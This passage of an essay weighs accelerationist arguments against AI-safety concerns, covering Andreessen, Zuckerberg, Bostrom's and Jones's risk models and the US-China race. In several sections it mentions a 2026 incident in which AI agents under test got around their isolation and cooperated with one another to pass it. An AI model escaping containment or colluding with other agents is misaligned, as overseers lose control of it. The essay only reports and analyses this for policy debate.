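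This argument is a sound warning to regulators but a weaker reason to expect safety, because trial and error can't protect against a mistake that leaves no one able to try again. Fitness in Fisher's sense also means only success at spreading, which isn't necessarily good for anyone.

Competition can reward carelessness, too. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives Boeing as one example. Its managers knew about a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight-control system and played it down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for seven years. Both companies paid large settlements and are still giants. So markets and courts do punish recklessness, but late, and regulators missed both problems.

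### A tool with no wants

Andreessen thinks the fear of AI killing everyone is a category error because it treats AI as a living thing. Billions of years of evolution primed animals to fight for survival, he argues, but AI is code that people own, use and control, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

Andreessen is right that there is little reason to expect AI to hate anyone or to crave dominance as a chimpanzee might. But the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on AI hating anyone or being alive. A chess program doesn't want anything in Andreessen's sense, but it will still take an undefended queen. The worry is that a system chooses actions because they lead to some result, and finds new ones when people block the old ones. The agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved this way, which Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster would not have led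 anyone to expect. They got around their isolation in order to pass a test.

The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" and infinitely patient when he lists its benefits, but describes it as only mathematics when he turns to its dangers. Zuckerberg no longer argues that the most advanced systems are just tools. He writes that an AI improving itself is by definition "directing and advancing its own goals".

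The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a newer, more careful version of the argument. He places the danger in one narrow type of system, which runs for days without supervision, has few limits on the commands it may execute, and keeps prompting a language model for bolder ideas. Ordinary coding agents, by contrast, have long lists of commands they will not execute. He regards the behaviour behind the 2026 hacking incident as plain negligence, like putting a fleet of experimental driverless cars on the motorway and hoping that one completes the route.

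Newport may well be right about the source of the danger. His account makes the attack less mysterious and suggests a remedy, which is to stop building that kind of agent. But companies build such agents because a system that works for days without help is worth a great deal of money. If the danger comes from commercial choices, that strengthens the case for regulating those choices, although accelerationists want less regulation.

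Andreessen also complains that the doomers' theory is unscientific, and asks what would falsify it. That was a fair question in 2023, when much of the evidence consisted of thought experiments. By asking it, Andreessen puts the burden of proof on the other side, but this doesn't resolve the dispute. The same question applies to him, since he names no observation that would persuade him that people might lose control of AI.

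### The record of past alarms

Andreessen argues that people panicked about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and that each turned out to be worth having. He considers the fear of AI another moral panic, one that also has features of an apocalyptic cult. He recommends the Pessimists Archive, which collects old warnings about new technology.

The record justifies some doubt, since a person who believed every alarm of the past two centuries would often have been wrong and would have missed out on many comforts. But Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where the archive records them. In 1974, chemists correctly warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut the use of those gases. When people act on a warning in time, it can later look like a false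 alarm.

Counting past cases also has limited value as evidence because nobody could look back on a technology that had wiped out humanity. People would see a clean record so far whether such technologies were impossible or only rare. Andreessen himself concedes that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern, and that the panic does not show there is nothing to worry about. He is right, so the history can justify asking doomers for stronger evidence, but it does not show whether they have provided it.

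### Delay as a form of killing

Andreessen argues in the manifesto that the immoral choice is to slow AI. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him as saying that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

The accelerationists' central point, that delay can lead to deaths, is hard to deny. If an AI-designed drug would save 100,000 people a year (an invented figure) and a pause delays it by two years, 200,000 people die who could have lived. Anyone who asks for a pause should admit to such harms.

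The word "murder" is harder to defend, because most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to invent the drug that would have saved them. If Andreessen rejects that distinction, a developer who rushes out a system that kills people would also be a murderer. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, and doubted that anyone was seriously calling for less AI in medicine. 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man. But he did have some real targets, as Fortune granted. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw no good use for generative AI at all.

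Two years later there was a real movement for slowing down, but its best-known demand is a ban on superintelligence. Under such a ban, researchers could still use narrower systems to predict how proteins fold and to screen drugs. How many people would die because of a pause therefore depends on how much medical progress needs the most general and powerful models. Those deaths would then have to be weighed against the lives that AI puts at risk.

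Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, claims that accelerationists have dropped the argument that "delay is murder" because it loses votes, and now cite the rivalry with China instead. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI rules, so he is describing his opponents. Zuckerberg's essay only partly fits Hyams's account, because Zuckerberg warns against giving foreign labs a lead but still promises cures, and sooner than he once expected.

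### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture happens when the companies that a rule is supposed to restrain end up shaping it for their own benefit. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how this starts. Baptists, out of conviction, supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they removed legal competition for a day. When Andreessen applies this to AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government protected a few large companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks regulation ends up serving these executives even when the fear of catastrophe is justified.

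Suppose every company needs a licence to train an AI model, and the audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank could not afford to open.

Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The biggest banks are much larger now, but they might have grown as much or more without the law, and he makes no comparison that would show whether it contributed to their growth.

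A bad motive does not make a claim false. A bootlegger who says that alcohol ruins families may be right. Andreessen partly admits this when he writes that one must also consider the arguments on their merits, but he soon returns to his opponents' motives. Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links about people whose universities pay them "to attack AI" and found a Stanford project that had listed many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

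The accusation also applies to people who oppose regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which benefit from having few rules. The leading companies also disagree about what serves them, since, according to Gage, OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposite sides. Anyone who distrusts arguments from people with money at stake will have to distrust many prominent arguments.

The charge of regulatory capture is still a useful test for particular laws. It has little force against a law that applies only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue, because such a law leaves start-ups alone. But a law that requires every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would amount to a ban on open-weight models. Their developers publish the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The law might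 still be right, but its advocates should admit that it would benefit established companies that sell access to closed models, whatever the lawmakers intended.

### The state that could stop AI

Andreessen argues that AI, unlike plutonium, consists of mathematics and code, and that anyone can learn to build it from free courses. He concludes that only a totalitarian power could stop it, perhaps a world government that monitored every computer and sent men in helicopters to seize graphics chips. He says such a government would leave no society to protect.

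This is right about small models but mostly wrong about the largest ones, which need enormous numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that the chips are therefore a key point of intervention. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, he said the race would not go on at anything like its current pace if nobody in the world could get that many chips. Inspecting the largest data centres is intrusive for their owners, but far less intrusive than watching every laptop. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and drug factories, and Andreessen leaves out the options between that kind of oversight and tyranny.

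Krueger's answer gets weaker with time. Engineers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so a limit that covers only giant data centres today might have to cover much smaller ones in ten years. This is a problem for a permanent ban but not for a slowdown of a year or two, so supporters of a ban need a better reply to Andreessen than supporters of a slowdown do. Supporters of a ban would also have to trust whichever governments controlled the chips.

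### Does everyone having it make everyone safer?

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg worries more about concentrated control of AI than about the technology itself. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to repair and harden their systems. He thinks the most dangerous situation is one where a lab trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

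His point about secrecy is a good one, and it is awkward for Anthropic. A company that holds back its best model for safety may, for a while, be the only one with anything like it. If its judgement is poor or someone steals the model, nobody outside the company will have a comparable model to respond with.

In the lawyer example, one side's skill cancels out the other's, but this is not always true of weapons. To stop an engineered virus, defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine, manufacture it and reach billions of people, while the attacker only needs to succeed once. Giving both sides the same AI would speed up the defenders' laboratory work but help much less with manufacturing and vaccination. Zuckerberg acknowledges that biological risk calls for extra humility because there are few precedents. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and promises to change strategy if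 harmful examples appear, but by then a model with published weights could not be withdrawn.

His case is stronger for software. A repair to a widely used program can reach millions of machines overnight, and he points out that companies have relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after security incidents. His proposal to give the government early versions of new models, so that it can fix critical systems before release, would help defenders under almost any policy. However, many organisations are slow to install repairs.

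Zuckerberg hopes to contain loss of control in the same way, with many agents under different owners checking each other as competitors do in a market. The Hugging Face attack suggests this plan might fail, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately found each other and cooperated. But those agents all came from one developer, and Zuckerberg wants several labs whose models have different values. Researchers could test whether such models would compete or collude.

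Zuckerberg says the greatest threat to the balance he wants is a self-improving AI that learns to get perhaps 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. If a lab with 5 per cent of the world's computing power achieved this alone, it would have the equivalent of 500 units, against 95 for everyone else, and handing out personal agents beforehand would not have helped. He proposes that Meta, the other frontier labs and the cloud companies build enough computing capacity to reserve the large majority for people's own purposes, watch the self-improving systems closely, and "coordinate and adjust" if one misbehaves. This would be a voluntary agreement among rivals in what he calls probably the most competitive industry in history. It brings him much closer to Amodei's position, though his plan does not include embedded evaluators.

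His argument about alignment is also hasty. He reasons that billions of people will adopt only agents they can trust, so once they have adopted and scrutinised them, developers will have solved alignment to individual interests. But people adopt products with faults they cannot see, and an agent's years of good service as a shopping assistant are weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave if it could escape correction.

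Some critics doubt that Meta would spread power. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* argues that "access is not power", since a personal agent from one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user control over AI. Tech Policy Press contrasts the language of balance with Meta's record, including layoffs that shrank the share of staff outside engineering. Zuckerberg has offered Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, but notes that Meta remains founder-controlled.

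Zuckerberg's support for open models has also wavered. In July 2025 he promised superintelligence for everyone in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), but Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that he wanted the company to be careful about what it released openly. A year later Meta was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and promising to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) describes them as the largest American open-source models. A company can have good reasons to change its mind about openness, but if it does, nobody can rely on that openness as a safeguard.

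### Allies who want different things

People who share these arguments do not all want the same future. Libertarians care most about preventing state interference. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathiser welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant" but calls himself more moderate in practice. The *Notes* suggest an archipelago of small, competing states, each with its own form of government.

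Nationalists need a strong state. The investor Joe Lonsdale praises effective accelerationism (e/acc) because he hopes for a cultural and technological renaissance in the West. Andreessen wants business, science and government to work together to beat China, which is a large exception to leaving things to the market.

Open-source supporters can clash with nationalists, because publishing a model also makes it available to Chinese companies. Zuckerberg tries to satisfy both groups. He would keep export controls on chips but let Americans use foreign open models. He also defends distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs), although Hyams attributes much of China's progress to it.

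These alliances hold when the question is whether to pass a safety law, but they would be strained if the US government tried to restrict open models on national security grounds.

### Those who would welcome a successor

In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord say they have "no particular allegiance" to biological life. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to leave the human body behind to reach the stars. The two argue that if every species had feared the ones that branched off from it, humans would never have evolved. They also don't worry that unconscious machines might inherit the universe, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete such machines. They give no evidence for this, though their goal of spreading consciousness would fail if machines that felt nothing filled the galaxy.

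More prominent people have said similar things. Google's co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction by AI as "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The same article quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), who said that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". Krueger told the Canadian MPs that some people in the industry are motivated by this view, as well as by money and the fear that someone else will build AI first. These quotations are too few to show how common the view is in the industry.

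In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related accusation against utilitarians at AI companies, who need not be accelerationists. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, whoever enjoys it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trillion artificial minds, each as happy as a person, could replace 10 billion people. Someone who counted only the total would accept a plan with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone and creating nothing, because the remaining 10 per cent chance of a trillion happy lives is worth 100 billion lives on average, ten times as many as the plan puts at risk.

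In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion among effective altruists, a commenter who would like to see flourishing artificial minds replied that wanting them is no reason to build superintelligence now. The commenter argued that a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal, which would benefit neither people nor AIs, so even those who want a successor have to solve alignment first. The commenter also thought there must be a way to create such minds without wiping out humanity. The argument removes most of the support the successor view seemed to give acceleration, at least for anyone who thinks alignment is still unsolved.

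A moral theory can have an ugly conclusion and still be true, and slave owners also disliked the conclusions of impartial reasoning. Hendrycks defends an alternative called eigenism, which gives more weight to those with whom a person has closer connections. One problem with eigenism is that, on the commenter's reading, a family dog would count for about 75 per cent as much as all strangers from different cultures combined. But people can object to the gamble without a rival theory, because it would put eight billion people at risk and the employees of an AI company have no right to take that risk for them.

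### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a position between the camps in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has made life far better and that people lose a lot when it is delayed. But he thought AI, unlike earlier inventions, could become a new kind of mind that surpasses people, and he took the risk of extinction seriously. He therefore proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, preferably without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. Examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, and software that engineers can prove to be secure. He calls this d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic.

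Andreessen, too, wants AI used for defence against hackers, germs and terrorists, and Jacobs wonders who would organise this if the government stayed out of the way. Andreessen thinks people should build the defences while AI continues to advance rapidly, but Buterin would also like a way to slow it down. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed ways to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two if the danger became acute.

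Buterin's idea is hard to apply because the same technology often helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Somebody would have to decide which projects count as defensive, and a reader who agrees with the *Notes* would distrust that person as much as any other regulator. Yudkowsky's followers would add that no vaccine or secure program will hold off a superintelligence. Buterin's idea is more promising against misuse by people. Better ventilation would save lives in an engineered pandemic, and would reduce ordinary flu whether or not anyone ever built a superintelligence.

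## How much risk would the promised benefits justify?

Accelerationists point to the people who will die if AI arrives late, while safety advocates focus on the deaths that will follow if it arrives before anyone can control it. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have tried to weigh these losses against each other. Depending on their assumptions, the highest acceptable risk of extinction ranges from almost zero to more than 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much a richer or longer life is worth to someone who already lives well, and on whether people not yet born count.

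### Extinction against growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, and each year carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, a figure Jones calls "completely made up". He also notes that an AI that could transform the economy is the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

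Jones compares income with lives by putting a dollar value on a year of life. Americans typically value one at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, so society should keep going. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume. Once it is worth ten years' consumption, the risk cancels out the gain from growth, and society should stop.

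How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for wellbeing, u, in which c is consumption as a multiple of today's and the number γ (gamma) sets the speed of the decline:

- u = ū + log c, if γ = 1
- u = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is greater than 1

Jones assigns death a value of zero and uses a constant, ū, to make being alive better than death. He sets ū so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption.

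With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $4 million to $8 million. A year of life is worth 6 + log c years of consumption. This value reaches 10 when people are about 55 times as rich as today (log c = 4). That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long at this risk is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

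With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, would rise to 6.5 if consumption doubled, and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A year of life is then worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when people are only 57 per cent richer. Society should stop at that point, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, it should never start in either case.

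Jones finds the cautious version more believable. If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. But Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that this kind of formula uses the same number to describe how a person trades consumption now against consumption later and to set how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Evidence about how people save and spend can't settle the second question.

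### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones assumes that all the risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that would still be worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
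|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk is justified, whereas longer lives change it a great deal. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". A year of life gained makes up for a year lost, while extra income is worth less the more people already have.

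Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so with 1 per cent annual mortality the rest of a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A person who took a 25 per cent chance of losing those 67 years would still have 50 on average, so longer lives would justify that risk even if incomes did not rise.

Accelerationists usually offer weaker support than this for the claim that delay leads to avoidable deaths. But the argument assumes that narrower systems could not bring much of the same gain. Jones also compares AI with no AI at all, and he accepts that waiting until the risk is lower may be best.

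### What people alive today could gain

Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, so his latest paper on it surprised some of his admirers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient who will die soon without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

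The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 were more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

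The 97 per cent figure is a poor guide to policy because it assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait while researchers reduce the danger. In one case, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year gives people a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. That matters only in the 80 per cent of cases where the launch would have gone well, so it lowers their chance of a long life by about 2 percentage points. Safety research raises that chance by about 2.1 points a year at first. The net gain from waiting is small, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay as 8.1 months. The best delay is 9.4 years if the starting risk is 50 per cent, and zero if it is 5 per cent.

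The best delay of 8.1 months changes under other assumptions. If people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future, it grows to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If, in addition, extra years of life lose some of their value as they accumulate, the best delay is 1.1 years.

Bostrom takes that last adjustment from health economics. It is mild, since a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much on his curve. Nobody has had to choose between living 40 years and 1,400, so studies of ordinary patients are weak evidence for how to value lives that long. He concedes that much longer delays would be justified if a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. He rejects that view because people who find long life unappealing may be thinking of illness and loneliness,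 which superintelligence might cure.

If Bostrom had to give advice, it would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most from the real system. This assumes that the system stays contained while its makers study it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

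### People who are not born yet

In 2003 Bostrom had reached a far more cautious conclusion. His paper "Astronomical Waste" first argued for haste, because if humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay would forfeit an enormous number of lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a late start would lose only a small fraction of that future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million.

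The two papers can agree on every fact and still give opposite advice. Imagine that launching superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of killing all 8 billion people, that waiting five years lowers this to 8 per cent, and that a successful launch ends all other deaths. (The risks are invented.)

- **Launch now.** The expected number of deaths is 800 million.
- **Wait five years.** About 310 million people die in the meantime. An 8 per cent risk to the remaining 7.7 billion adds about 615 million, for a total of 925 million.

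For people alive today, launching now is better by about 125 million lives. But waiting raises the chance that future people will exist by 2 percentage points. If there could be a trillion of them, that increase is worth 20 billion lives, and the case for waiting is overwhelming. Waiting would still be better with a little over 6 billion future people, which is fewer than are alive now.

But concern for future people does not always favour caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. In the 2003 argument, later generations get the benefits whether AI comes early or late, provided humanity survives, whereas in Jones's model they get them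 only if AI is developed now. Concern for future people is therefore a good reason to wait, but it can count against a permanent ban.

Waiting for perfect safety would also be risky, because humanity would still face other dangers, such as nuclear war, that a safe superintelligence might reduce. Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He found that selfish actors would rationally accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might only persuade them to launch an AGI.

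No model can settle the moral dispute over whether future people should count at all. Some philosophers hold that a person who never exists has lost nothing. Others think extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent everything that might have come after. Jones admits that his model leaves this out, since it treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

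Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many living people care about future generations, so even a calculation limited to the living should include that concern. Bostrom does allow for people caring about each other, but he reasons that grandparents' preference to wait for their grandchildren's sake is roughly offset by grandchildren's preference to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This covers only concern for people who are already alive, so it doesn't answer Häggström's objection.

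### Does waiting make anyone safer?

Every calculation that favours delay assumes that the risk falls in the meantime. If it doesn't fall, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours launching immediately even at a risk of 95 per cent, and never launching at 99 per cent. It also favours immediate launch if a 50 per cent risk falls each year by only 1 per cent of its current level. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the chance of extinction. Amodei believes a year or two could greatly reduce that chance, which implies a fast rate.

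A badly designed pause could raise the risk. Bostrom worries that work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ends. He is more comfortable with a leading company pausing to use its head start for safety work, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. Conclusions about pauses can also depend on small technical details. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, but in August 2025 he found an error in his code. The corrected version showed that a pause was best in some cases.

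Spending on safety may reduce the risk from AI without delaying its benefits to the sick. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. Under most of the assumptions Jones tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk was worthwhile, even counting only people alive now. His weakest assumption is how much the spending would achieve. His main case assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the risk that spending can remove. This is a guess, although he tests a wide range around it. Even so, people who reject every argument for a pause still have a strong reason to fund safety research.

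### Who takes the gamble, and who collects?

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but if a company launches superintelligence, all eight billion people face the risk whether or not they agreed to it. Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

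A majority vote would also bind the people who lose it. A woman with terminal cancer might reasonably accept a risk that her healthy neighbours would reject. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But launching it would impose a new danger on her neighbours, whereas a vote against it would leave her with one she already faced.

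Jones's formula gives a similar result for income. In the logarithmic case, the average American should refuse a risk of 2 per cent a year in exchange for faster growth. Someone who lives on $4,000 a year should accept it, because a year of life is worth only 3.7 years' consumption to them. Someone who spends $4 million a year should refuse even a 1 per cent risk, because a year of life is worth 10.6 years' consumption to them. By this reasoning, the rich executives who build AI should be more cautious than almost anyone.

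But in the formula, everyone gets the same 10 per cent growth. If the populists are right that most of the gains will go to a small elite, the poor would share the danger without the reward. The executives might gain far more than 10 per cent, along with fame and influence. Neither Jones nor Bostrom models this unequal distribution, which could reverse the conclusion about who should want to hurry.

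### How likely is the catastrophe?

The remaining input is the probability of catastrophe. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Jones reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and that the averages were above 10 per cent.

Forecasters have been less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2 per cent for superforecasters and 12 per cent for AI experts.

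All of these numbers deserve limited trust. AI researchers know how to build the systems, but that does not make them good at predicting how the systems will affect society. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that were resolved within a few years, and they have had no such practice at predicting extinction. In the same tournament, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI models reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, which doesn't prove that they also misjudged the danger. Both sets of estimates also predate the Hugging Face attack.

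Estimates of the risk differ enough to change the decision. With γ = 2, Jones's limit for an AI that only makes people richer is 4.9 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate is far below that, the surveyed researchers' 5 per cent is almost equal to it, and Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is well above it, though his figure covers more than extinction. If AI also halved mortality, the limit would rise to 29 per cent, above all three estimates, and only someone as worried as Christiano or Yudkowsky would refuse. Both limits assume that the only choice is between this AI and none.

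Bostrom responds to such uncertainty by choosing a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date. In one of his models, a developer who does not know whether a system's risk is 1 per cent or 99 per cent keeps testing it, launches if it passes repeatedly, and holds back if it fails. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests quickly reveal a very dangerous system, but they are bad at distinguishing between moderate risks. A system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass three tests in a row 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent chance would do so 51 per cent of the time.

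## How is rivalry with China used to set the risk aside?

Jones and Bostrom write as if humanity could choose when to launch a dangerous AI. Many politicians and executives argue that the United States has no such choice, because China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped. Under this "race argument", a country must not slow its AI development, because a rival would then gain the lead. The people who use it disagree about much else, including whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

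### Four premises and a conclusion

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the argument from four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it while rivals do not.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing to AGI, or probably will.

The conclusion is that the country should race too, avoid rules that slow its own frontier developers, and try to slow its rivals.

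To support their timeline, proponents can point to forecasts such as *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece that predicted AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. They argue that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage because it could do most human work. The owner could then run laboratories and factories at a speed no rival could match, and turn that into military power. AI could also take over the research that improves AI, in which case, as Amadori and colleagues explain, even a small lead would keep growing. Proponents expect the leader to acquire weapons such as coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

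Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why racing then looks rational whatever the other side does. They give each outcome a score, of which only the order matters. The American score comes first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and score 2, though each would score 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, now between states. The two philosophers reject these scores because they think a race would endanger even the winner.

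The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most official American statement of the conclusion in November 2024. In the first of its 32 recommendations, it asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". People might well struggle to control such a system, but the Commission treated it as something a government can acquire. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that both parties were eager to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

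None of the four premises is about safety. Someone could accept them all and still refuse to race because they expect AGI to kill the winner along with everyone else. To reach the conclusion, a speaker also has to deal with that danger. Speakers do this in at least five ways, often without distinguishing between them.

### "Every month counts"

The simplest version of the argument is that American rules on AI would let China take the lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). If the lead is seven months and a testing law delays each new American model by two, the lead shrinks to five, provided China keeps the same pace. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against him in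 *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Companies also use this version when they lobby. In its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. Copyright has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but the same argument can be made against any rule that slows a developer down, since the delay could help China a little.

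This version of the argument doesn't deny that AI might cause a catastrophe, but usually doesn't mention it. To object to a safety rule on these grounds, a speaker has to compare the delay with the harm the rule would prevent. Mentioning only the delay assumes that the rule prevents little harm. A two-month delay might be worth accepting for a test that catches a model able to design a pathogen, but not for a pointless form.

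### One catastrophe against another

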